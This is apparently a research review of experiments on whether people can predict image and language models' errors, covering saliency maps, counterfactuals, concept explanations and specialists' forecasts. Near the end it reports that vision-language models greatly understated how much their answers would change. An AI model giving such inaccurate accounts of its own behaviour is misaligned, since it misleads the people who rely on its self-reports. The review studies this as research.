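In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used an algorithm to choose the examples, assuming that people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember. At each step, the algorithm adds the example that should most improve people's decisions about when to rely on the AI, both on that example and on similar cases.

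The researchers tested this on text questions with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people each worked through nine examples. For each, they answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, compared two contrasting cases and wrote down a lesson.

Only 25 of the 50 people wrote the right lessons, even though the AI's error boundary was much simpler than a real classifier's. Others drew lessons that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians. In a later test, those who had written the right lessons scored 62.8 out of 100 for accuracy, and the others scored 53.5. Carefulness may explain part of this difference, since careful people are likely to do better at both tasks. All 50 people together scored 58.2, hardly more than the 57.6 of an untaught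 group, although that group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore gave people written rules. Their program looks for groups of similar images on which people would do better if they relied on the AI more, or less, than they usually do. A language model describes each group, and the program searches for images that contradict the description. For one group of road scenes, the first description mentioned highways at night. The program found a similar picture outside the group that showed many cars, and the language model eventually added that the highways were uncongested.

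The researchers tested the rules with blurred road photographs in which people had to say whether there was a traffic light. An object detector from 2015, Faster R-CNN, gave its answer and confidence and drew a box around any light it found. In each lesson, people judged a photograph and learned whether they and the detector were right. They then read a description of the group it came from, with figures for how well people and the detector did on that group, and could browse more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. About 50 people in each condition then judged 20 photographs:

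| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detector alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the detector, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the detector, after examples and feedback only | 80.4% |
| People with the detector, after examples, feedback and written rules | 82.6% |

The full lessons improved accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over no lessons. This moderate effect, about 0.55 standard deviations, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone had already read a summary of the detector's accuracy, including that it was right on 62% of pictures with one to four traffic lights and 90% of those with more than five. The lessons therefore seem to have helped more than a simple list of strengths and weaknesses alone.

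It is less clear that the written rules were responsible. The group that received only examples and feedback scored 2.2 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their examples also came from sets of images found by a different algorithm, so the rules were not the only difference between the two kinds of lesson. The full lessons made no difference in a second experiment, in which people answered text questions with the help of a language model.

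In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) showed people a warning beside each image from a group on which the AI often erred, so that people didn't have to remember the rules or decide when they applied. For instance, a warning could state how often the AI confused two kinds of woodpecker. Each person labelled 30 images. The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary images, two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in another.

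People who saw both the AI's answers and the warnings identified birds more accurately than people working without the AI, and more accurately than the AI alone. Each condition had about 25 people. The warnings helped most with the woodpeckers, where people who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse than people who had no AI. The warnings made no clear difference for two kinds of wren or for any group of satellite images. People working alone were already right on about 90% of the satellite images, so they had little room to improve. A warning can also fail to help because the person does not know the right answer either.

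These image experiments measured how accurately people and an AI worked together, not how well people predicted the AI's failures. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* points out that team accuracy and prediction can differ. A person may correctly expect the AI to fail on a question and still be unable to answer it. People can also catch an error they didn't predict by checking the AI's answer on the screen.

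### Which failures are worth teaching

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* proposes two measures for deciding whether a failure pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern

A pattern leaves most errors unexplained if its coverage is low, and causes many false alarms if its error ratio is low. The study treats an error ratio of 0.5 as high enough to teach, so the model may be wrong on only one in three cases that fit the pattern. That may be a good reason to check the model's answer, but someone who predicted failure in every such case would be wrong twice as often as right. The error ratio must be above 1 for these predictions to be right more often than wrong.

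By these measures, the images that at least one of Ho-Phuoc's students mislabelled are a poor lesson about the best network, because their coverage is 64% but their error ratio is only 0.10. "Objects in strange poses" comes closer to the threshold, with an error ratio of about 0.49 for Ollikka and colleagues' five classifiers, though the image set favoured difficult poses.

Better models may have fewer failure patterns to teach people. On school mathematics problems, five topics met the 0.5 threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and together covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one topic met the threshold for the more capable GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2% of that model's errors.

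The same study directly tested whether teaching improves predictions. Twenty people, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 questions. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. The study had no untaught group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions twice.

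The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, where people seem to have applied descriptions that did not fit. People had the same difficulty after practising on groups of pictures. Training therefore needs to teach people the patterns and also let them practise recognising those patterns in single cases like the ones they will later judge.

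People may still be able to learn to predict failures of current vision-language models. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that several leading models share a small set of recurring failure types. When two models both failed on a question about a photograph, they failed in the same way 71% to 76% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because there were few types. But given only the photograph and question, a simpler model could also learn to predict when and how the larger models would fail, so there are visible signs of failure to learn from.

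Nobody appears to have tried teaching people these failure types. Such lessons might partly carry over from one model to another, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues found informally with two older question-answering systems. They would not carry over completely, because the reported overlap in the newer models' errors implies that two models with equally many errors share only about half of them.

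## Whether explanations improve predictions

People who have been taught a classifier's general weaknesses still have to decide whether those weaknesses apply to the next picture. An explanation concerns the classifier's answer to one picture. If it shows that the classifier is relying on something odd, a person may be able to predict an error without having studied the classifier beforehand.

Some explanations are saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's label. Yang and colleagues made theirs in 2021 by masking parts of each image. Software can also make them by tracing a label's score back through the network's layers. If the map for a photograph of a wolf marks the snow but not the animal, the classifier may well call a husky in snow a wolf too.

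An example-based explanation shows other pictures for comparison. If a photograph of an accordion looks more like the example pictures of breastplates than those of accordions, a person has some reason to expect the classifier to mislabel it "breastplate".

### Maps and examples for natural adversarial images

Folke and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on 160 people, using 89 photographs from 30 categories. ResNet-50 had labelled 30 of the photographs correctly and mislabelled 59, of which 29 were ordinary ImageNet photographs and 30 were natural adversarial examples. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels ResNet-50 had given. One option was always the true label. A quarter of the participants saw only the photograph, and the others also saw a saliency map, four example pictures (two for each label), or both.

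The published results are coefficients that add up to the log-odds of a correct prediction, which convert to a probability as follows:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

For a natural adversarial example without any explanation, the log-odds are −1.06, which gives 26%. A saliency map adds 1.01, which brings the log-odds to −0.05 and the probability to 49%. The same calculation for the other cases gives these figures for a typical participant:

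| Explanation | Natural adversarial errors predicted | Ordinary errors predicted | Correct answers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency map | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

Without explanations, people were no better at predicting errors on natural adversarial examples than on ordinary photographs. The oddness of such images helped Nartker and colleagues' participants pick them out, but it did not help here, perhaps because the true label was always one of the options and people could see that it fit.

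All three kinds of help made people predict more errors, but also made them doubt more correct answers. Signal detection theory can separate better judgment from greater suspicion. The table treats a prediction of the wrong label as a prediction of failure:

| Explanation | d′, natural adversarial errors | d′, ordinary errors | c, natural adversarial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
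| Saliency map | 1.58 | 1.46 | 0.82 |
| Examples | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Both | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Saliency maps seem to have slightly improved people's ability to tell errors from correct answers (d′), but their main effect was to make people more willing to predict failure (a shift in criterion). People would have predicted about 43% of the natural adversarial errors if the maps had changed only the criterion, and about 31% if they had changed only d′. Examples also made people more willing to predict failure, but worse at telling errors from correct answers. Showing examples with a map was worse than showing the map alone.

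The improvement from maps is uncertain because false alarm rates were very low, about 3% without maps and 5% with them, and at such extremes d′ depends on the exact shape of the bell curve. With a logistic curve, which has slightly thicker tails, the gain in d′ for natural adversarial errors shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.17. The figures are for a typical participant judging a typical category. Averages over all participants and categories would be closer to 50% and give a lower d′, so these values are not directly comparable with the 0.60 from Yang and colleagues' 2021 experiment.

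### How people read a saliency map

The 2022 theory by Yang and colleagues, in which people compare a map with the one they would have drawn for each label, helps to explain why a map can both help and mislead. The theory measures how similar the two maps are on a scale from 0 to 1, and assumes that

P(map | label, image) ∝ e^(λ × similarity)

where λ determines how strongly people react to a difference. With two labels, this gives

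new odds = old odds × e^(λ × difference in similarity)

Suppose a person thinks a classifier is three times as likely to answer "barn" as "flagpole". The map marks the weathervane, so it is more similar to the map the person would draw for "flagpole" (0.8) than to the one they would draw for "barn" (0.3). If λ is 4, the odds of "flagpole" rise by a factor of e^(4 × (0.8 − 0.3)) = e², or about 7.4, from 1:3 to about 2.5:1. The person now expects "flagpole" with a probability of about 71%.

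If the person would mark the same region for both labels, the difference in similarity is zero and the map does not change their prediction. This is likely for two species of fox, since most people would mark the animal in either case.

The theory fitted the results of an experiment with 41 people who saw no maps and 46 who did. Maps raised fidelity by 8 percentage points on average but lowered it on 33 of the 89 images. Fidelity rose by 14 points on the images that ResNet-50 had mislabelled and fell by about 3 points on the others. The formula predicted a similar pattern, although it doesn't use whether the classifier was right. This suggests that ResNet-50 relied on unexpected parts of the image more often when it was wrong. But it sometimes relied on them when it was right, and a map could then lead people to mispredict its label.

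### Guessing the wrong label from five options

Saliency maps made predictions worse when people already knew that the classifier had failed. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers photographs that an ImageNet classifier with 78.67% accuracy had mislabelled. The workers saw the correct label and had to pick the classifier's answer from five options, of which the other four were random ImageNet labels. Some workers also saw five saliency maps of each photograph, made by three methods.

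In the first experiment, workers picked the classifier's label 81% of the time without maps and 73% with them. The two groups of photographs were different, and many people worked on both. The photographs without maps included more errors between similar-looking things, which were easier to guess, but this accounts for only about 2 points of the difference. For the second experiment, Shen and Huang used 200 new photographs, the same ones for both groups, and let nobody take part in both. Accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them:

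| Probable cause of the classifier's error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| It relied on only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The two things look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| It relied on the background or scene | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The reference label was wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Errors in which the classifier confused similar-looking things account for nearly all of the net loss. Without a map, people could guess these errors by simply choosing the option most like the correct label. If the photograph shows one breed of dog and only one of the five options is another breed, that option is probably the answer. A map of the dog adds nothing to this strategy, and five maps may distract people from it.

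In both experiments, maps made people worse at predicting errors caused by the background, though each experiment included few such photographs. In one such error, the classifier answered "shower curtain" for a bathroom without a curtain. The map marked scattered bathroom features, which may not have made people think of a curtain. Maps may have helped slightly when the classifier had relied on part of an object or named another object. These differences could be due to chance, but they make sense because a map can show people which part or object to look at.

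Differences in the labels offered can explain much of the disagreement between these results and those of Folke and colleagues. Folke's participants could choose the true label and usually did, so a strange map could help just by making them doubt that the classifier had chosen it. Shen and Huang's workers already knew that the classifier was wrong and could not choose the true label. A map could help them only by showing which wrong label the classifier had chosen, and that label was already fairly easy to pick out from four random foils.

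### Explanations that contain the answer

In both studies, as in Yang and colleagues' 2021 experiment, the maps contained clues to the answer people had to predict. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary map that encodes the classifier's label. Anyone who could read the code would predict every answer without learning how the classifier works.

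Counterfactual explanations can reveal nearly as much. A counterfactual image is a copy of a picture with small changes that should make the classifier give a different answer. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) made such copies for a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "not pneumonia". The analysis included 118 people, few with health care experience, who predicted the classifier's answers for 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified. People in a pilot study had often projected their own reasoning onto the classifier, so the researchers asked participants for their own diagnosis before each prediction. Participants could then use a slider to blend the X-ray into either its counterfactual copy or one of two kinds of saliency map.

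People who saw the counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers much better than those who saw either kind of map, by about 1.5 standard deviations. The counterfactuals were altered copies of the X-rays, and they changed the classifier's answer about 95% of the time. Pneumonia appears as cloudy areas in the lungs, so if a copy looks clearer than the original, the classifier almost certainly answered "pneumonia" for the original. But a person who understood this could work out most answers without judging which X-rays were difficult.

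The people who saw counterfactuals learned something about the classifier. When asked afterwards what it paid attention to, they mentioned cloudiness more often than the others. Mertes and colleagues did not test whether this helped people predict the classifier's answers for new X-rays when no explanations were shown. They also had no group that worked without explanations from the start, so they could not measure how much either kind of explanation helped.

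An explanation that contains the answer does not help people who cannot interpret it. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) designed an "oracle" map to be as helpful as possible. It highlighted images according to simple rules, so most test images with the same correct answer had the same pattern. The participants had experience with machine learning and first studied 32 training examples.

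In one task, they judged which of two ResNet-18 classifiers was more likely to be right about an image. Both classifiers were supposed to detect trains and buses, but one had learned from wrongly labelled pictures and effectively detected cars, vans and trucks. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's answer. The table shows the results for people who had explanations during both training and testing:

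| Explanation | Chose the better classifier | Predicted the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad saliency map | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM saliency map | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle map | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without explanations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups were small, with margins of error of about 10 points on each score, so the oracle's true benefit could be zero or more than 20 points. More importantly, people scored well below 100%, even though the patterns revealed most of the answers. Their written comments showed that they interpreted the oracle maps in very different ways.

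Ordinary saliency maps may even have made a simple pattern harder to notice. When the classifier had found no train or bus in the original picture, blurring did not change its answer. Among people who saw no explanations, 83% mentioned this when describing the classifier, compared with 12.5% of those who saw the maps. Some people who saw Grad-CAM maps wrote instead about the angle of the vehicle or streaks of similar colour.

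### What people learn from maps

Researchers can find out whether saliency maps teach people anything lasting by showing the maps during practice and removing them for the test. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues came close to this design in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). They asked 64 people with a technical background whether VGG16, a network from 2014, would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Beside each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half also saw saliency maps for these 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they had to judge.

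Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for the others, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Participants overall predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, but only 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the missed animals. These figures imply a d′ of about 0.61 and a c of about 0.51, so people could again partly distinguish the network's successes from its failures but were reluctant to predict failure. They expected the network to be right on 67.3% of the photographs, but it was right on only 42.9%.

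The maps influenced what people thought about. Participants listed the features they believed mattered to the network. Among those who saw maps, 84% of the features listed were things a map can mark, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% among those who did not. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as the background or colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a classifier may also fail because of poor contrast or lighting, which no map can assign to a particular spot. People who focus on the marked features may therefore overlook these causes.

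Colin and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind, with 1,150 people, and removed the explanations completely during the test. Participants went through three rounds. In each, they studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups saw one of six kinds of saliency map during practice. A control group saw maps that marked visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round for two of the six kinds of map and for the comparison groups:

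| Images | No maps | Unrelated maps | Grad-CAM maps | SmoothGrad maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Two plant families, from their leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

The husky classifier, an InceptionV1 network, had learned to rely on the background. It misclassified half of the images people saw, so they could not reliably predict its answers just by identifying the animal. The maps showed them a simple rule about snow and grass that they could apply to new images. This is the clearest evidence that saliency maps can improve foresight, because people made their predictions without the maps. But the classifier's errors followed an unusually simple pattern, because the researchers had chosen its training images to make it rely on the background.

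Some kinds of map also helped people with the leaves, which they could not tell apart by shape, but none of the six kinds helped with the foxes. ResNet-50 often confused the two fox species, so this test was the closest to predicting an ordinary classifier's errors. Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps show which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. For example, a map may mark the ears of both foxes without showing whether their shape, size or colour matters.

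They found that maps were less useful when the marked areas looked similar in the two classes, which supports this explanation. But three sets of images are too few to be sure that similarity was the cause, because the sets also differed in many other ways. The theory of how people read maps also predicts that a fox map will be useless, because people would mark the same areas for either species.

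More accurate maps would not necessarily solve the problem. Colin and colleagues measured how well each kind of map identified the parts of the image that affected the classifier's answer. The kinds that scored best were not the most useful to people, and were sometimes among the least useful.

### Results across many studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 55% reported at least one comparison in which maps helped, 30% at least one in which they hurt, and 70% at least one in which they had no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies found different effects under different conditions. These percentages give small and large studies equal weight, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

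The results depended mainly on the task. Maps usually helped people judge the AI only when it was wrong, but when people classified the images themselves, maps usually helped only when the AI was right. The most consistent benefits came from tasks where people looked for a bias or a fault, as in the husky example. Müller found no consistent benefit in any of the studies that asked people to predict the AI's answer. Maps did not help in the three that required people to understand why an AI had misclassified images. These include the experiments by Shen and Huang and by Colin and colleagues, so the review partly summarizes the same evidence.

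Müller also describes how people tend to infer that the AI is correct when a map marks an informative part of an image. This bias could make errors harder to predict. A classifier that confuses two kinds of fox may produce a map centred on the fox, which looks reassuring whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Concepts instead of locations

Concept-based explanations are meant to show both what a classifier has recognised in an image and where. They name or illustrate visual patterns that recur across many images. For example, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) describes bird-classifier explanations that show several snippets of beaks with a particular shape.

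*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an error that a concept explanation could make understandable. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary saliency map shows which areas of the photograph mattered. The concept explanation links the ground to the dirt in other pictures of shovels, and the astronaut's legs to the ski trousers people wear when clearing snow. The explanation makes sense of a label few people would have guessed, but the example does not show that it would help anyone predict the next error.

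*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether concepts help people predict a classifier's answers for new images. Its method finds a small set of internal features that is enough to reproduce the classifier's answer. It then blurs different regions of the image until a feature switches off, which shows that the region supports that feature. The experiment compared this method with CRAFT and an older concept method by having 465 people study explained images and then make predictions for new ones.

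The new method produced better predictions than the other two for huskies and wolves and for otters and beavers, but people who saw no explanation did best for kit foxes and red foxes. They were right 84% of the time in the last round, much more often than the people in Colin and colleagues' fox experiment, so there was less room for improvement. Still, concepts have not yet solved the problem that saliency maps had with similar-looking animals.

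People also overlook a model's mistakes about features they could check by eye. In an experiment reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants sorted sparrows into two species with the help of a model that first listed features such as breast colour. Participants could correct these features. They changed 33% of those that differed from the reference description and 5% of those that matched it, so they could spot some errors but left most of them alone. About a third of the participants never changed anything. The reference descriptions applied to whole species, so some apparent mistakes may have been accurate descriptions of an unusual bird.

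### Explanations in words

Vision-language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which need no special skill to read. No published experiment appears to have tested whether these explanations help people predict a current model's errors on images. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) cites one study in which explanations of text answers helped people detect errors, but several in which plausible explanations led people to rely on wrong answers. A fluent explanation may reassure people the way a neat saliency map does.

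Written explanations of failures are also often wrong. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) tested whether a LLaMA model could explain why another vision model was unreliable on particular images. About a fifth of its explanations were correct, rising to about a third when it also saw a copy of the image altered to make the vision model more reliable. Further training on sample explanations improved the results considerably, but someone must first work out the causes of many failures to write those samples.

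Models are also poor at describing what affects their own answers. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, withheld part of the input from vision-language models, such as the image or the text. They asked each model whether its answer would change if it received the missing part, then supplied that part to check. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and condition, answers changed more often than the models had predicted. In the task with the largest effect, the median rate of change was 70.1%, while the median predicted rate was no higher than 9.6% in any task. A person who relied on the models' predictions would have expected far more stable answers.

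## Whether experts predict failures better than lay people

Most participants in these experiments were lay people. At least 62% of the 68 saliency-map studies in Müller's review used lay people, about 9% used specialists in the subject of the images, and 6% used AI experts. Of the 149 people in the baseball experiment by Glasgow and colleagues, 66% had no experience with image classifiers. Better-informed people might predict failures better than these groups did.

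Three kinds of knowledge could help people predict a classifier's errors. Machine learning researchers know how classifiers work and what commonly goes wrong with them. Specialists such as radiologists and entomologists know the subject of the images, so they usually know the right answer. People who have used one classifier for a long time know which errors it tends to make, even if they don't know how it works. No published study appears to have asked experts and lay people to predict a classifier's errors on the same images, with enough people in each group for a reliable comparison.

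### Knowledge of machine learning

Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave researchers a short version of their failure-prediction task, without feedback. A researcher in visual question answering was right 80% of the time, and a computer vision researcher from outside that field was right 60% of the time. Lay people without feedback had scored 62.7% on the full task.

The paper calls this comparison anecdotal, and it seems to rest on one person of each kind. If each had judged 20 questions, the scores would be 16 and 12, a gap that chance often produces. If the gap is real, familiarity with this type of system helped a lot, while general knowledge of computer vision helped very little. A specialist would have known, for example, that such systems often answer from the first few words of a question and tend to answer "white" when asked about a colour. Lay people can learn these patterns from feedback.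 In Meding and colleagues' experiment, even the two observers who knew nothing about research on convolutional networks beat chance, so technical knowledge isn't essential.

### Specialists' predictions of medical models

Only one study appears to have asked people who read medical images to predict an image model's answers. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, recruited seven radiology residents and a medical student. The model, AlbuNet, checked X-rays for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Participants first gave their own diagnosis of an X-ray. They then studied four other X-rays with the model's answers and saliency maps, saw a saliency map of the original X-ray, and predicted the model's answer for it.

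The model was wrong on four of the eight X-rays. On average, participants correctly predicted its answer on six of the eight, with individual scores from five to seven. Someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and always expected the model to agree would have scored four.

This is weak evidence of foresight, because the maps came close to displaying the answer. AlbuNet estimates how likely each pixel is to show pneumothorax and bases its answer on those estimates. The maps showed these estimates, from black (zero) to white (certainty), so a large bright area meant the model had probably answered "pneumothorax". No participants made predictions without a map, so the study can't show how well they would have done from the X-ray alone.

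Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024), in *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, ran a similar test with 11 specialists in Alzheimer's disease. The model sorted patients into three groups using tables of data, such as memory scores and brain measurements, rather than images. After studying five cases with explanations, the specialists predicted the model's answers for five new ones. They were right 35 times out of 55, or 64%, compared with 33% for guessing. Even when they were right, they sometimes credited the model with medical reasoning that it hadn't used. For example, one patient's brain measurements had counted against the model's answer of Alzheimer's, but both specialists who mentioned them thought they had supported it.

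Radiologists have also forecast a model's overall score. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, had 26 newly qualified radiologists take ten mock exams of 30 X-rays each. After each exam, the radiologists rated how well Smarturgences, a commercial AI tool, would have done, on a scale where 5 meant half correct and 10 meant all correct. Their average rating stayed between 6.0 and 6.6, while the tool's accuracy on the X-rays it could read ranged from 58% to 96%. The ratings rose slightly with the tool's scores (a correlation of about 0.4), but ten exams are too few to rule out chance. The radiologists' ratings of their own performance tracked their scores no better.

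Shelmerdine and colleagues conclude that the radiologists slightly overestimated the tool, but this is true only relative to how the radiologists rated themselves. They gave themselves and the tool almost the same average rating, about 6.3, although they scored 85% and the tool scored 79.5% on the X-rays it could read. If a rating of 6.3 is taken literally to mean about 63% correct, they underestimated both. By contrast, the lay people in Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment expected an AI to do much better than they did.

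### Do subject experts project more?

Yang and colleagues found that familiar labels made lay people better at predicting a classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors. This problem could be worse for radiologists, because many X-rays that would puzzle other people look obvious to them.

The mock exams show how much this could matter. The published counts allow the 259 X-rays that the tool could read to be grouped by how many radiologists read them correctly:

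| Radiologists who were correct | X-rays | Tool's errors | Tool's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | 148 | 14 | 9% |
| 50% to 90% | 91 | 29 | 32% |
| Fewer than 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

How difficult radiologists found an X-ray helped predict whether the tool would get it wrong. A forecaster who flagged every X-ray in the lower two rows would have caught 39 of the 53 errors (74%), with a false alarm rate of 35%. That gives a d′ of about 1.0, similar to the figures for Ho-Phuoc's students and tiny photographs. But this forecaster would need to know how 26 radiologists had done on each X-ray.

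A single radiologist who flagged only the X-rays they would misread themselves would have caught far fewer errors. Based on the counts for individual X-rays, the average detection rate would be between 21% and 42%, even if radiologists always knew when they were wrong. For example, the tool reported a fracture on a normal X-ray of a child's shoulder that all 26 radiologists read correctly, so a radiologist using this method would nearly always miss that error.

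Projection is still a reasonable policy for the easy X-rays, since the tool was right on 91% of them. Lay people would probably find almost every X-ray hard, so they could not use difficulty to tell the safe ones from the risky ones. Subject experts may therefore be better than lay people at ranking images by risk of failure, but more reluctant to predict failure. In signal detection terms, they would have a higher d′ and a higher criterion. Nobody appears to have tested this.

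The exam ratings give little sign that radiologists simply projected their own performance onto the tool. The published spreads of the ratings imply a correlation of only about 0.2 between how radiologists rated themselves and how they rated the tool. However, people may judge a whole exam differently from a single X-ray that looks obvious.

Some X-rays may also contain signs of an AI error that are unrelated to how hard the image is for people to read. *CheXthought* (2026) collected chest X-ray readings from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, and trained a vision-language model to predict from the image where readers would disagree with each other and where the AI would disagree with them. These predictions were meant to separate X-rays that are ambiguous to experts from those on which the AI is likely to depart from the experts' consensus. The readers did not try to make this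 distinction themselves.

### Catching errors already shown

Most studies of specialists using medical AI test whether the specialists can reject a wrong answer after seeing it, not whether they can predict one. Subject knowledge helps people recognise errors they are shown. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), people judged whether a classifier had labelled handwritten numbers correctly. They recognised 77% of its errors on familiar digits, but only 43% on digits from Kannada, an Indian script they didn't know.

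Even specialists miss many of a model's errors when they can see its answers. In a later part of the pneumothorax study, Folke and colleagues showed participants the model's answers and asked whether they would certify the model for similar images. Participants refused in 39 of the 64 cases where the model was wrong and in 18 of the 64 where it was right. When they certified the model after seeing a wrong answer, they usually said that they agreed with the answer.

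A model's wrong answer can also mislead a specialist who would otherwise have been right. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* reports that when pathologists saw a wrong answer from a liver cancer model, their odds of making the correct diagnosis were about a quarter of their odds without the model. This was true at every level of experience.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight pathologists each reviewed 115 cases with the help of an AI. In 19 of the 35 reviews where they missed the diagnosis, the AI was also wrong. Those 19 came from only six cases, all with low AI confidence scores and visible problems, such as artefacts or awkwardly cut tissue. Pathologists might have been able to use such problems as warnings before seeing the AI's answer, but this was not part of their task.

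### Experience with a particular system

Knowing a system's limits can help people predict its errors when medical knowledge doesn't. One pelvic X-ray in the mock exams showed Paget's disease, which thickens and deforms bone. Almost all the radiologists recognised it, but the AI tool classified the X-ray as normal. The tool had learned to detect only seven kinds of abnormality, including fractures and fluid around the lungs, and Paget's disease was not one of them. Anyone who had read that list could have predicted the error, even if the X-ray looked easy.

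Other weaknesses become apparent only after a system has made errors. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* reports that a review of one algorithm's missed diagnoses in colon biopsies revealed a weakness on two kinds of inflammation, lymphocytic and collagenous colitis. A pathologist who knew this could watch for those conditions. But errors look more predictable once people know about them. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* discusses this hindsight bias in radiologists' reviews of missed diagnoses. A fair test would therefore have to record specialists' forecasts before they saw the system's answers.

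Specialists can use a system for years and still differ in how they view it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Over time, they disagreed with the AI much less often when it reported an embolism. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that its reports were usually right, or become more willing to defer to it. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected its findings far more often than others. If they had all learned where it errs, their responses should have become more alike.

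### Paying people to find failures

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost also paid online workers to look for web pages that a classifier for adult content or one for hate speech would get wrong. These were not image classifiers, but the study shows how much such a search depends on feedback and pay.

In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then showed them the classifier's classification immediately. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages that it had flagged as hate speech, because these were easy to find, but the researchers mainly wanted hate speech that it had missed. In the final version, the researchers split the two kinds of error into separate tasks and paid workers up to 50 cents per error, depending on the classifier's confidence.

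The adult-content classifier had misclassified about 25% of the pages workers submitted for it, and the hate-speech classifier had misclassified 27%. When people checked pages sampled evenly across the classifiers' confidence levels, they found errors in 16% and 9%, respectively. The errors the workers found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the classifier had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless.

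Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, applied the same idea to pictures. Online workers asked questions about a photograph until the model, which had won a 2020 competition, gave a wrong answer. They could skip the photograph after three questions or stop after ten. Other workers checked the results. The model got 37.7% of the 75,669 questions wrong, and workers needed an average of 5.25 questions and nearly four minutes to get each wrong answer. These figures don't quite agree, since a 37.7% rate would mean one wrong answer for every 2.7 questions. If 5.25 is right, the rate was only about 19%.

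Neither rate is evidence of much foresight, because the model also got about a quarter of ordinary questions wrong. Part of that quarter reflects disagreement about the right answers, since people score only about 81% on the ordinary test. But the people who wrote the ordinary questions had been told to ask something that a smart robot probably couldn't answer. They had no model to try their questions on, so their task was closer to a single forecast. The 2020 model answered most of their questions correctly.

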